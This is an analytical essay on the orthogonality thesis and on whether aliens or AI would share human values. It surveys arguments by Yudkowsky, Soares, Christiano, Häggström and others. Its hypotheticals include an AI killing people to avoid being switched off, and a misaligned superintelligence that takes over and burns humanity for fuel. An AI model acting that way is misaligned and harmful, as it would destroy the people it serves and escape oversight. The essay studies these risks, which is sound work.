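The argument starts with someone who must sell large numbers of titanium cubes to feed her family. She learns metallurgy, finds suppliers and improves her furnace. When she finds the cubes boring, she keeps going because she still has to feed her children. In the workshop, she chooses each action by calculating which one will produce the most cubes. Another mind could make the same calculation but have it connected directly to its actions, with no family to feed. It would make cubes just as well and have even less reason to stop.

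The page says the second mind could get top marks in an ethics exam. It could work out which action is kindest more accurately than any human, just as it could predict which jokes people will laugh at. But it chooses the actions it expects to produce the most cubes.

The argument is a general recipe for building such minds. If an intelligent being could pursue a goal for pay, some other mind could pursue it for its own sake. People will do nearly anything for enough money, so the recipe covers nearly any goal. The argument also supports the page's version of the thesis, which is close to strong orthogonality and holds that wanting a thing for its own sake is almost never much harder than wanting it as a means.

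However, the worker can rely on her customers to decide what counts as a titanium cube, and she can ask them if a new alloy makes this unclear. The other mind has no customers, so its goal has to be defined precisely enough to cover such cases, including ones that come up only after its understanding of matter has changed. This may make the mind harder to design than the argument implies, but it doesn't make it impossible.

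*Emergent Morality in AI Weakens the Orthogonality Thesis*, a LessWrong post, accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about final goals but finds it weak as an account of how a mind would pursue them. For example, a cube-maker that needs titanium from suppliers may have to keep its promises. Armstrong had already written that a machine skilled in cooperation would stop cooperating once that was no longer useful. A supplier could therefore trust the cube-maker only while it still needed titanium from others.

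### Fictional evidence

None of these arguments relies on a story. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, which he wrote before the stories, gave readers a way to judge whether the stories add any support. *Fictional evidence* is his name for treating what happens in a story as though somebody had observed it. According to LessWrong's *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, he first used the phrase in a talk in 2003.

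When Yudkowsky tried to discuss advanced AI, people kept bringing up *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. They reasoned as though the war in *The Terminator* had happened on another planet and might happen here too, even though they didn't believe the films were prophecies. Yudkowsky once caught himself doing the same thing. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as a sign that linking brains to computers wouldn't make people much cleverer, he objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realized he was arguing about a fictional character's medical condition.

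He gave two reasons why even a careful author's story is not a forecast. The first is that a forecaster can say "I don't know" or assign probabilities to several possibilities, but an author has to choose one. He illustrated this with a hero whose weapon is a titanium sword with 30 percent probability, a crowbar with 20 percent and a black discus with 45 percent. The second is that a story directs attention to one possibility out of an enormous number. It takes 100 bits of evidence to pick out one possibility from 2<sup>100</sup> equally likely ones, because each bit halves the number remaining. After 98 bits only four are left, so nearly all the evidence is needed just to find the few that deserve attention. Someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has singled out a possibility without first gathering that evidence.

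The Babyeaters are improbable as a prediction about real aliens. Suppose their history depends on ten independent details, such as the shared pens and the lack of separate sexes, each with a 50% chance of occurring. The chance of getting all ten is 1 in 1,024, even though each detail makes the species easier to picture. Yudkowsky also started with the baby-eating and invented a history to explain it, so his story is no evidence that even one alien species in a billion eats its children.

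A story could in principle do better against a claim that something is impossible. A single possible exception would refute the claim that every intelligent species must come to love and protect its young. But writers can describe impossible things without readers noticing. The ships in *Three Worlds Collide* travel faster than light, which doesn't show that real ships could. The novella lets readers look for a contradiction in the idea of a clever, honourable species that eats children. Many will find none, and some will realize they had been assuming that clever minds must agree with them. Showing that such a mind is possible takes an argument like Armstrong's or the one about cubes.

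Yudkowsky defended his use of fiction in *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?*, which he published on 9 February 2009, soon after the novella. One reader had found himself agreeing with Yudkowsky more after reading the novella and took this as a sign of manipulation. Hanson had complained about the choice and order of its dilemmas. Yudkowsky replied to both that he had set out his explicit arguments before publishing the story and had made the Superhappies' case as strong as he could. Another reader thought he had done this for their argument but not for their ending, which got one rather dull instalment while the other ending got two eventful ones.

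Yudkowsky's main defence was that fiction can be a valid moral argument. He thought *Uncle Tom's Cabin* was one, because it made readers feel what it was like for an enslaved mother to lose her child, and human morality depends partly on that ability to sympathize. He also thought abstract argument was easier to abuse, because it is much easier to assert that slavery is good for the slave than to write a believable story in which it is. He conceded, though, that some readers will still treat a story as something they saw happen, and that no story can be a rational projection of the future.

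The defence works for what a story can reveal about its readers. Someone horrified by the winnowing has learned something about their own values, whether or not Babyeaters exist. *Uncle Tom's Cabin* could also teach readers about the world, because real people were suffering as it described. Yudkowsky recognized this, writing that if the enslaved had felt nothing, the novel would have deceived everyone it moved.

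In *The epistemic value of speculative fiction* (2015), the philosophers De Smedt and De Cruz argue that stories let people examine a philosophical position more fully than a bare thought experiment does, because readers become absorbed and care about the outcome. But they cite an experiment in which people read a story containing an invented fact and afterwards claimed to have known it all along. Another study they report weakens Hanson's case for reading philosophers instead of fiction. Professional philosophers judged several versions of the trolley problem, in which one person's death can save five, and despite their training they gave different answers depending on which version they saw first.

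### Whether the Babyeaters show orthogonality at all

The Babyeaters are also difficult to use as support for the thesis because their values come from their history. If their ancestors had had fewer young or more food, they would presumably not have become Babyeaters. The species therefore illustrates that values are contingent on the past, but not that a mind's values are independent of how it came to exist. The plot depends on a close connection between the Babyeaters' values and their origins.

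The orthogonality thesis doesn't deny this connection. Armstrong said he was trying to show only that certain combinations of goals and intelligence can exist, not that the two vary freely as a mind develops. Even if every evolved species loved its children, a mind that ate its children would still be possible. A reader who takes the Babyeaters as an example of orthogonality may confuse possible minds with likely ones and conclude that evolved values are random, which the story contradicts.

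The Babyeaters' history fits the thesis in one respect, since they went on valuing the winnowing while their intelligence rose enormously. The Pebblesorters likewise kept their one value as they grew cleverer. But each species is at most one point on Bostrom's graph, and the thesis is about nearly all the points. To cover them with stories, a writer would have to invent a plausible history for every goal, including counting the sand on Boracay. The argument about cubes needs no history, since it applies to any goal that somebody could pursue for pay. Biko's machine is the best example of the thesis in these stories, because its designer could have written any other number in place of 91.

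### The Go player that thinks about everything else

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Müller and Cannon accepted the orthogonality thesis in one sense but denied that it supports the usual argument that AI could wipe out humanity. The first premise of that argument is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon thought "intelligence" means different things in the two premises. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, the same kind humans have but more of it. Since humans can question whether their goals are worth pursuing, a machine with general intelligence could too. Müller and Cannon therefore accepted orthogonality only for instrumental intelligence, which finds ways to reach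 a goal without questioning it.

Müller and Cannon illustrated the problem with an imaginary program that is superhumanly good at Go. People who worry about AI expect the program to realize that it can't win if someone turns it off and that killing everybody would improve its chances, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon found this distinction arbitrary. They compared the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier, who follows orders within a fixed situation, and a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war.

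The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agreed that a superintelligent Go program could think about every sentence on their list, but said it need not conclude that they are all true. Greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to believe false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If the program takes "more important" to mean "produces more wins at Go", it will judge the sentence about more important things to be false, and its intelligence will help it avoid the mistake of believing it.

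Müller and Cannon's example of the general supports Häggström more than they intended. She gives up the battle to win the war, and she reconsiders everything except whether to win it. A machine could likewise reason about things beyond the game board and still have winning at Go as its only final goal. Human beings do sometimes give up their deepest goals, as Müller and Cannon say. Häggström thought this happens because people don't know clearly what their final goals are, so they try different ones until something suits them. He may be right, but then his reply applies only to minds with clearer goals than ours, and a machine with a confused mixture of goals might revise them as people do.

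He also described a case in which a machine with a precisely defined goal would change that goal. A more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures a paperclip maximizer and can read its code. It threatens to destroy the maximizer and every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer adopts its goal. If the maximizer obeys, the AI will maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. The maximizer works out that surrendering will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. The Pebblesorters' AI could change its goal in a similar way if it met a stronger machine with other interests, but not because anyone had persuaded it that heaps don't matter.

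### Moral realism as a tall order

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximizer couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was better by some more fundamental measure and switch to that goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did this had never really had the paperclip goal. It must have wanted something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal". He later admitted that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that a mind can have making paperclips as a stable final goal, which his opponents deny.

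Häggström gave the name Moral Realism Tall Order to three requirements: an objectively true morality must exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to discover it, and any such agent that discovers it must be moved to act on it. Philosophers dispute all three. If each had an even chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance of all three would be 1 in 8. Häggström was more sceptical than that, but he didn't give the combination a probability of zero. He concluded that this possibility lowers the risk from AI without removing it.

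Even if all three were true, people might not be safe. Bostrom had discussed the possibility that only pleasure is good. If so, a perfectly moral superintelligence might convert all matter, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. He suggested a compromise in which humanity would keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe would be used to maximize pleasure. These terms are more generous than the Lady 3rd's, but a superintelligence that cared only about pleasure would have no reason to accept them.

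Bostrom had also answered the realists more directly in 2012, arguing that even if anyone who fully grasps a moral truth must act on it, an agent might plan brilliantly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp such truths. *The Domain of Orthogonality*, a post on the GreaterWrong site, objects that if moral truths motivate by themselves, they would rule out a large part of his graph. The objection depends on whether a mind can understand people well enough to outwit them without understanding what is good. The cube-maker seems able to, since it passes its ethics exam. A realist can reply that it doesn't truly understand its answers, because anyone who did would stop making cubes. But then predicting people, passing exams and making cubes don't require this deeper understanding, and a machine without it could be just as powerful.

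*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's more practical objection that anyone who really accepts the thesis can't regard education and knowledge as ways of making people morally better. But most human pupils already care about other people to some extent, and knowledge can help them act on that concern better, as it improved the Pebblesorters' heaps.

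### From "possible" to "likely"

Other critics accept that strange minds are possible, but say that people prove this modest claim and then act as though they had shown that AI will probably, or almost certainly, have strange goals. The word "orthogonal" adds to the confusion, because statisticians sometimes use it to mean "uncorrelated". One critic asked members of the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good, what the thesis implies. Of 16 people, 14 chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. Some may have meant only that neither strictly determines the other, and when the critic reworded the poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about possibility.

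In *Counting Arguments and AI*, SE Gyges traces the mistake to the size of the space of possible minds, which Yudkowsky stressed in his argument about descriptions a trillion bits long. Gyges compares this to the creationist argument that evolution could never have found a working protein because hardly any of the possible proteins do anything useful. But evolution changes proteins that already work rather than picking them at random, and the result is often another that works. In the same way, AI developers start from existing systems and human-produced data, so the number of terrible minds they could build in theory is weak evidence of which mind they will build.

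A six-digit lock has a million possible combinations, and only one opens it, but its owner nearly always opens it on the first try. The wrong combinations matter only if she has forgotten the number. If she gets even one digit wrong, however, the lock stays shut. Counting an AI's possible goals likewise cannot settle how much a small error in them would matter. Gyges expects AI to tolerate small errors better than a lock does, so that a machine with slightly wrong goals would still be nearly as good, while Yudkowsky expects many small errors to be fatal.

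Gyges goes too far in saying that people who expect disaster have no other real reason for it. Yudkowsky and Soares write on the page about cubes that the orthogonality thesis implies nothing about how easy it is to give an AI any particular goal. They argue separately that gradient descent tends to produce complicated preferences that nobody intended. That may be false, but it is a claim about training, so neither the stories nor the thesis can help with it, and people can test it by looking at trained models.

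### Whether competition would favour intelligence itself

In April 2026 a LessWrong post called *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argued against the strong form of the thesis but accepted the weak form. It agreed that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible and that intelligence doesn't lead to human morality. But it argued, following the British philosopher Nick Land, that minds that survive competition will come to want more intelligence for its own sake.

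The argument is that keeping a fixed goal burdens a machine. A machine that wants paperclips has to keep its concept of a paperclip intact while its understanding of physics changes radically. It has to go on caring about paperclips after learning that the goal was an accident of its training, and reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. It must also defend itself against rivals without these burdens. *Orthogonality is Expensive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related point about design, that being able to pursue any goal at all puts a system at a heavy disadvantage.

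A small disadvantage in growth can matter if competition lasts long enough. Suppose one machine's resources grow by 10 percent per period and a paperclip maximizer's grow by 9.9 percent, because it uses a little of what it has to look after its goal. If they start level, the first machine will have about two and a half times as much after 1,000 periods. But if the paperclip maximizer starts with ten times as much, its rival needs about 2,500 periods to catch up, and the maximizer can use that time to destroy the rival.

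The author thought the strongest objection was that a machine with a stupid goal needs to win only once, because it could then prevent any competitor from arising. In the post, the author answered that the winner would still need more and more intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it can't foresee. In the comments, the author added that Rome and the British Empire had dominated their worlds without escaping the pressure to adapt. Empires are a weak comparison because each generation of rulers had to teach its values to the next and did so imperfectly, whereas software can make exact copies of itself, as Bostrom had pointed out. A machine can also need intelligence without wanting it for its own sake, as the cube-maker's interest in metallurgy shows.

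Several readers thought the post argued against a claim the thesis doesn't make. One said that even strong orthogonality is about what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could design in a universe without rivals. This reader called it trivially false that every goal is equally likely to emerge from competition, and said the thesis doesn't imply it. The reply is fair if the thesis is a claim about design, but it is less useful to anyone who uses the thesis to predict what AI will want, since real developers compete and lack that understanding.

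Others accepted that competition shapes goals but doubted that it favours intelligence. One reader pointed to ants, which succeed because they fit their surroundings well, and imagined swarms of simple, quickly changing programs outcompeting clever ones. The author replied that ants aren't competing with us for control of the universe, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. Another reader suggested that the winners might be more like locusts, which only spread and consume. Selection favours whatever leaves the most copies, so the argument needs evidence that intelligence does this better than speed or numbers in the long run.

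The post lists observations that would count against its author's view. These include agents with rigid, narrow goals regularly beating agents that seek intelligence, and self-modifying systems protecting whatever goals they inherited. Another is AI models keeping exactly the goals they were trained on as they become more capable, even when their understanding of the world changes.

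## 2018 to 2024: whether evolved aliens would share more with us than machines would

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, regardless of their origins, but origins do affect which minds are likely. Wherever they evolve, creatures that live together have to keep enough of their young alive and deal with neighbours who may help or cheat them. If natural selection tends to solve these problems with parental love, reciprocity and sympathy, aliens may well have such feelings. An AI would come from a different process and might have none of them.

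The aliens in "Three Worlds Collide" have all three. The Babyeaters love the children they eat, and they admire the humans for holding their fire. The Superhappies weep over strangers. If such feelings are common among evolved species and rare among machines, the novella understates how far an AI's values could be from ours.

### Children and PepsiCo

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, took up the comparison in a 2018 essay on unaligned AI, meaning AI that isn't trying to do what its makers want. He asked whether some of these systems might still have values we would be glad to see flourish. He separated this from whether an AI can suffer, since we might owe a machine decent treatment without having reason to like its goals.

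Christiano had met many people who felt that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they chose to do. He thought they were picturing AI as something like our children, and wrote that it would be just as accurate to compare it to the corporations we create. Optimists imagine automated children spreading through the universe and making some strange equivalent of art, but an automated PepsiCo might spread instead, maximizing some strange equivalent of profit. He didn't think either comparison was close to the truth.

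Christiano's own example of an unaligned AI with good values was one that evolved in a simulation of the Earth, which programmers keep restarting until it produces an intelligent species with a civilization. He knew that nobody could build AI this way in practice. But if the simulated species came from exactly the same range of possible civilizations as humanity, he thought we should treat it as we would want it to treat us. He then considered making the simulated planets 10 percent smaller than real ones, or having the programmers fix some of the random events to favour life. His weak intuition was that these changes would not make a big moral difference.

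Christiano wanted people to test whether the simulated species was nice before trusting it, since he didn't assume that evolution guarantees good values. One commenter doubted that anyone could do this, given how little we understand about alien evolution and societies. Christiano replied that people who could rerun evolution could also watch how the species behaved under many conditions and ask some of its members to explain its behavior.

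Another commenter listed values that evolution might produce repeatedly. Most animals try to preserve themselves, those clever enough to benefit from curiosity are curious, and social species want relationships. The commenter argued that we share many of these values with the dinosaurs, so another million years is unlikely to remove them. This is plausible, but the Babyeaters also have these values. They are curious enough to visit an exploded star and social enough to die for their tribes, so two species can start with the same basic drives and still disagree about whether to eat children.

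### What made people kind

In October 2022, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published an essay comparing futures run by humans, aliens and AI. Bensinger assembled it from a draft by Soares and conversations between them, and it gives Soares's views in the first person. Soares expected human minds to overlap more with those of evolved aliens than with any AI built with methods like today's. He reasoned that similar processes had shaped humans and aliens, while developers select AI for being good at the tasks they set.

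Soares did not think evolution makes every intelligent species kind. He suggested that people came to care about outsiders because three conditions happened to coincide. First, our ancestors' success depended on more than their own families, so caring about others helped them. Second, they weren't clever enough to calculate how much each favour would benefit them, so they relied on general feelings of goodwill, which also reached people who could do nothing in return. Third, events moved too fast for natural selection to reduce those feelings.

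In *Niceness is unnatural*, another 2022 essay, Soares described a further advantage of caring. People are good at detecting when someone who wants a deal doesn't care about them, and those who are caught do worse, so the simplest way to seem caring is to care. He added that if developers found it fairly easy to give an AI this sort of caring, its lack of human taste in art or humour might not matter, because it could still cooperate with us.

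His account gives some reason both to expect and to doubt kindness in other social species. A species that could calculate exactly what each neighbour was worth would have less use for goodwill. A species whose members could read one another's minds might not need to care to be trusted. One commenter on Christiano's essay had already pointed out that a single superintelligent AI with no equals would not need empathy to get along with peers.

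### Guesses about aliens and machines

Soares gave probabilities for many of his expectations. He called them rough, unstable and off the cuff, and thought that more reflection would probably show some to be inconsistent or mistaken. He published them because they are more informative than "likely" or "unlikely".

| | Evolved aliens | Misaligned superintelligent AI |
|---|---|---|
| A lot of overlap with human values | Very plausible, though there could also be almost none | Not plausible |
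| Consciousness | Odds of 1 to 2 or 1 to 3 that many advanced species have it | 90 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 such systems would have it |
| Usual result if they control our part of the universe | Between indifferent and pretty good by human standards | A wasteland |
| Extreme results | The likeliest source of both the best and the worst | Much less likely |

He put the chance of a huge mistake in his thinking about alien consciousness at about one in four. He also guessed that a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. He admitted he had little argument for this beyond a sense that the problem is hard but not *that* hard, and that many species may be smarter or better coordinated than we are. A hive mind, for instance, would have no need to rush. He was inclined to guess lower, but humans, the one evolved species he could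 observe, seemed set on destroying themselves.

In one estimate, Soares supposed that humanity never built superintelligence. He gave evolved aliens a 50 percent chance of eventually taking over our part of the universe and misaligned AI built by aliens a 30 percent chance, which left humans a 20 percent chance of keeping it. The resulting odds, as percentages, are as follows.

| Outcome if humanity never builds superintelligence | Rough chance |
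|---|---|
| Strong utopia | 3% |
| Weak utopia | 15% |
| "Pretty good" | 21% |
| Indifferent, with conscious life | 15% |
| Indifferent, without conscious life | 42% |
| Weak dystopia | 3% |
| Strong dystopia | about 0% |

Misaligned AI wins in only 30 of the 100 cases here. An indifferent universe without conscious life is the outcome in 42 cases, so even if every AI win ended that way, about 12 would have to come from aliens or people. In that case, nearly all the better outcomes would come from evolved minds.

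These figures are one person's expectations, and we have no aliens or superintelligent machines to check them against. Much of the difference between aliens and machines also depends on Soares's beliefs about consciousness. He thought human consciousness arose partly from an awkward shortcut in our evolution, which other species might have missed and AI almost certainly would. He didn't explain the theory behind this, but he argued that a process can be very effective without being conscious. He imagined a time machine that performs random actions and resets the universe unless it ends up full of paperclips. The machine doesn't think, but the outcome would look like the work of a brilliant planner.

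The example shows that a process can reach a difficult goal without consciousness if it has unlimited retries. Aliens and AI systems don't have unlimited retries, so they have to predict and plan. The example doesn't show whether a mind could do that as well as Soares expected and still feel nothing, because the machine in it doesn't need to plan.

### How shared values can make things worse

Soares thought that sharing values with aliens might be bad for us. A mind that cares about the same things as people is more likely to produce much of what people love, but also much of what they hate. A machine that wants only paperclips would not care about children and so would have no reason to make them suffer, whereas the Babyeaters care deeply about children and eat 99 in every 100. Yudkowsky's preference for paperclips over Babyeaters fits this reasoning. Soares guessed that shared values would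 do more good than harm on average, but he was unsure.

The answer also depends on what a person thinks a good future requires. In Carlsmith's example, shaking a box of sand will almost never produce a good result if only a sandcastle counts as good, but nearly always will if anything except a sandcastle does. People who want love, art and friendship in the future want something as specific as a sandcastle, so they should prefer aliens, who might build something similar. People who mainly want to avoid suffering have less to fear from a lifeless universe than from one full of creatures that can feel, so they could accept all of Soares's guesses and still prefer the machine.

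Soares recommended "Three Worlds Collide" because he thought its aliens were really different from us. He expected many real species to be about as strange as those in the novella. Some would be closer to a machine that fills space with copies of one pattern, and others would be more like distant relatives. He guessed that the second kind was much more common, though he wouldn't have been surprised to be wrong.

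### The Ant Queen's Horde

His essay with Bensinger also includes ant-people who trade with humans because humans are too well defended to kill. The humans find them charming and make cartoons in which the ants discover friendship. When an ant-person objects that the humans are imagining "empathic levers" that its species never evolved, they fondly reply that the ants are cheeky.

Soares turned the joke into a parable in 2023. Travellers from Earth meet the Ant Queen's Horde and say how happy they are to have brethren in the universe. The Queen's drones reply that they would like little more than to murder the humans, take their resources and lay eggs in their corpses. Since the humans are too powerful to kill, the drones suggest trading instead.

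The humans suppose that the ants must not be sentient. A drone answers that the Queen is, and the translation machine indicates that the drones don't see why this matters. The humans have grown up on stories like *Ender's Game*, in which an insect-like species kills people without realizing they are sentient and is horrified to find out. They ask why a sentient queen would want them dead. The drones answer that she wants to use their resources, and send a bill for the answer. Finally the humans ask whether it is in the nature of sentient life to respect all other sentient life. The drones reply, "No, that's a you thing."

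Soares wrote the parable because people kept misunderstanding what he feared about AI. They thought he wanted the future to suit human tastes, as if he wanted AI to prefer vanilla ice cream to chocolate because he did. He said he would be delighted by a future full of strange minds having strange kinds of fun, and he wanted the Ant Queen to get what she wanted too. But he regarded this generosity as a human value. Humans can care about the Queen even if she doesn't care about them, and an AI would care about either only if someone found a way to make it care.

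The parable is a good answer to the view that any sentient creature will respect sentience. Soares invented the Ant Queen to make that point, so the parable doesn't show how common such creatures would be. His explanation of human kindness does suggest why a species like hers might lack it. In an ant colony nearly everyone is family, so a queen would gain little by caring about anyone else. Of the three feelings that evolution might be expected to spread, she seems to have parental care, since she evidently looks after her eggs, but not reciprocity or sympathy. She can keep to a trade when she has to, but apparently only as a matter of business.

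In a second parable in the same essay, an engineer doubts that the AI they are building will be obsessed with a single goal. A colleague replies that people, who would fill galaxy after galaxy with happy civilizations, might look just as obsessed to a machine that wanted only squiggles. The engineer still doubts that the AI's values will be simple, and thinks complex values would be good news for anyone who values complexity. The AI then becomes superintelligent and burns everyone on Earth for fuel, along with young alien civilizations around other stars. It fills the galaxies with puppet shows in which vaguely human figures act out exaggerated versions of whatever it learned to want in training. The shows are complex, since no two of the puppets' speeches are alike. But nobody is watching them, because the AI never had feelings and has taken itself apart to save resources.

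The parables express the difference Soares expected between evolved aliens and machines. The Ant Queen's universe would be dangerous for us, but at least she would be there to enjoy it. Christiano, who replied at length under the essay, thought the puppet shows seemed so bleak because Soares had made the AI's values sound silly and simple despite their complexity, and because he had the AI kill everybody along the way. Christiano most wanted to dispute the idea that the AI would kill everybody.

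### A trillionth part of kindness

Christiano agreed that intelligence doesn't automatically make a mind kind. He also thought an AI takeover would have about a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people. He objected to the much more confident claim that an AI would care so little about humans that it would kill them all just to use their atoms.

Christiano began with how people treat creatures that have no power over them. People kill cows to get things they want, but most also care slightly about whether cows get what cows want. That concern is for the cows themselves, so well-made models of cows would not satisfy it. Christiano thought that humanity as a whole would spend well over a millionth of its resources on protecting the preferences of whatever weak creatures happen to exist. He called this kindness, and it is much weaker than the love of all sentient life in Soares's parable.

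An AI might need to care only very slightly about existing creatures to leave humanity a good future. If it controlled 10<sup>20</sup> stars and spent a trillionth of its resources on respecting the wishes of existing creatures, humanity's share could be as much as a hundred million stars. Soares accepted that people now alive would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI cared this much in precisely the right way.

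Christiano then asked how likely such slight kindness was. Humans, the only species of their sort that anyone has observed, have it. Yudkowsky had argued that human kindness depended on many accidents, such as our need to trade favours, our inability to keep exact accounts of them, our use of empathy to understand one another, and the history of our religions. As Christiano understood him, this made kindness unlikely in aliens and essentially impossible in AI. Christiano thought the list showed only that kindness in one species isn't strong evidence about others. To conclude that the chance was near zero, Yudkowsky also had to assume that kindness is a very strange thing for a mind to have.

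How unlikely the list makes kindness depends on how its items combine. Suppose there are ten, and a species becomes kind only if all ten occur. If each has an even chance, fewer than one species in a thousand will be kind. But if any one of the ten can produce kindness, and each has only a 10 percent chance, about 65 percent of species will be kind, because the chance of missing all ten is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35 percent. We can't tell which calculation is right from a list of things that contributed to human kindness.

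We also can't conclude much from the single observed case. After one kind species out of one, Laplace's rule, which gave the odds for the barrel of coloured balls, puts the chance that the next species is kind at 2/3. Someone who started out as if they had already seen 99 unkind species and one kind one would put it at 2/101, or about 2 percent. Soares, summarizing the argument to check that he understood it, suggested starting at around 50 percent and lowering this to perhaps 10 percent, but not to 0.1 percent, to account for the human accidents. That seems a fair reading of the evidence about aliens, but it is less convincing for AI because our one case is an evolved animal.

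Christiano's argument persuaded one reader that evolved aliens had a somewhat better than 5 percent chance of being kind, but not that machines did. An AI might contain an accurate understanding of kindness, and even behave kindly, without valuing it, just as the cube-maker could pass an ethics exam.

Another reader doubted that humans were such a good example. This reader hated factory farming and would have spent much of their own money to end it, yet could imagine a perfect future without chickens and saw no reason to add any. If unusually kind people feel this way about chickens, a slightly kind AI might feel the same about us. Christiano could answer that not wanting more chickens is different from killing the ones that exist, and that his definition of kindness covers only existing creatures. But the two can be hard to separate over a long period, because a species that nobody harms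 can still die out if nobody cares whether it continues.

### Help that goes wrong

Soares's main answer was that caring slightly about others is not enough to make a powerful mind safe for them. He used himself as an example. He might spend five dollars to satisfy the preferences of every fish. But he would rather spend the money on satisfying them in a way that eventually led the fish to become cleverer and learn the meaning of friendship, which is kind by his own standards but not something the fish asked for.

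Giving weak creatures what they ask for could also harm them. Soares pointed out that many teenagers hold foolish philosophies, and some would commit themselves to one permanently if they had the power. A creature's preferences may be inconsistent, in which case a helper could lead it through a series of changes, each of which it accepts, to a state it would have rejected at the start. To avoid these harms, a helper would have to work out what the creature would want if it knew more and thought longer. Soares found it plausible that many minds would care a little about satisfying weaker creatures in some sense, but he was much more doubtful that they would make this extra effort.

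Christiano thought Soares was making ordinary decency sound harder than it is. He argued that if the creatures hate what someone is doing for them, that person can try something else. He imagined humans arriving among a weaker species that could talk. The humans might make many mistakes, but they would ask what the species wanted, learn that it didn't want to die, and not kill it. Another reader suggested that anyone worried about ruining an alien's life could leave it alone.

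The Superhappies are the obvious counterexample from fiction, since they understand that Akon objects and decide to change humanity anyway. Asking is therefore enough only if the stronger side will accept the answer. But unlike Christiano's slightly kind AI, the Superhappies care intensely about human pain. A mind that set aside a trillionth of its resources for us might not bother to correct our lives, unless it was so powerful that doing so took almost no effort.

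Leaving creatures alone is also simpler to define than making them happy. One participant proposed it as a first approximation to kindness: the stronger mind gives the weaker ones some resources and doesn't interfere. This addresses part of Soares's worry that nobody can say exactly what kindness means. But it wouldn't protect Babyeater children, whose parents would keep eating them.

A further objection was that even real kindness might change beyond recognition if a mind thought about it for long enough. The mind might come to care as much about all the creatures that could exist as about those that do, and then replace the existing ones with something it liked better. Christiano replied that this objection applied to human thinking too, and that most people would not expect human thinking to lead there. If he was wrong, slight kindness would be no protection, whether it came from an alien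 or a human.

### Carlsmith and the baby-eater behind the curtain

Carlsmith uses the Babyeaters to explain why Yudkowsky trusts neither nature nor intelligence to produce good values. Religious thinkers have long found the suffering of children especially hard to reconcile with a good God, and Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov refuses heaven because of it. Carlsmith treats the Babyeaters as Yudkowsky's version of this problem. Nature made them eat their children, and they chose to continue when they could have stopped. For Yudkowsky, intelligence is just nature better organized, so in Carlsmith's words "that old baby-eater, re-appears behind the curtain", now smarter and hungrier.

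Carlsmith adds examples of real animals, including a mother crab who stands in a crowd of her own young, eating them. Such animals show that natural selection can produce species without parental tenderness. They are weaker evidence about intelligent species, which may need long childhoods and a lot of help from one another.

He also asks what moral realists should expect. If we can discover moral truths by reasoning, as we do truths of arithmetic, intelligent aliens and advanced AI should both come to agree with us about morality, though they still might not care about it. This gives no reason to expect aliens to be closer to us than machines, since both could reason their way to the same truths. Anyone who expects aliens to be closer has to argue from how aliens came to exist.

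Carlsmith attributes to Yudkowsky the view that the goodness people recognize comes from what he calls the human heart. On this view, nature is indifferent, but the surroundings in which humans evolved happened to make them care about pleasure, love, friendship, sex and power. An alien's heart would also have come from its surroundings, which for the Babyeaters included a pen with too many children in it. Evolution would therefore give aliens strong feelings about some of the things that matter to us, but the details of their history would determine what those feelings were.

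The assumption that machines would share little with us is also open to doubt. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a 2024 post, suggests that people often judge unaligned AI by a stereotype, the paperclip maximizer, and assume that without extraordinary efforts an AI's preferences will be alien or random. Although today's language models didn't evolve as we and the Ant Queen did, their developers train them on an enormous record of what people have said they care about, while she learned nothing from human beings.

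## 2025: the Correct-Nest birds and the fleshlings

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares took their case to the general public with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. Nearly every chapter opens with a parable, and they returned to prime numbers for the one about what such an AI would want. Its aliens are birds that care about the number of stones in a nest, much as the Pebblesorters cared about the number of pebbles in a heap.

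### Vanilla bird seed

The technical writer Tom Johnson (2026) lists the first correct numbers of stones in a nest as 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 in his *Book review of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'*. A correct nest feels right to the Correct-Nest aliens, as 2 + 2 = 4 does to us, and they don't think of these numbers as primes. They see a nest with the wrong number of stones as a moral tragedy.

On the book's website, *Orthogonality* continues the parable with a conversation between a boy-bird and a girl-bird that puts Yudkowsky's 2008 theory of "right" in plainer words. She has said she would be surprised to meet aliens with a sense of humour, and he takes her to mean that jokes and nests are arbitrary. She answers that he loves vanilla bird seed and couldn't make himself prefer chocolate, so his taste isn't arbitrary in the sense of being up to him. But no argument would give an alien the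 same taste, and an alien could learn to detect good jokes without ever laughing at one.

The boy-bird then argues that by the time aliens could edit their own minds, they would probably be travelling between the stars, so they could surely spare the minute share of their wealth needed for correct nests and better joke books. The girl-bird replies that he is imagining aliens who care a little about nests but are too stingy to act on it. She says aliens wouldn't care about nests at all, and if they wanted new goals, they would choose ones that served the goals they already had.

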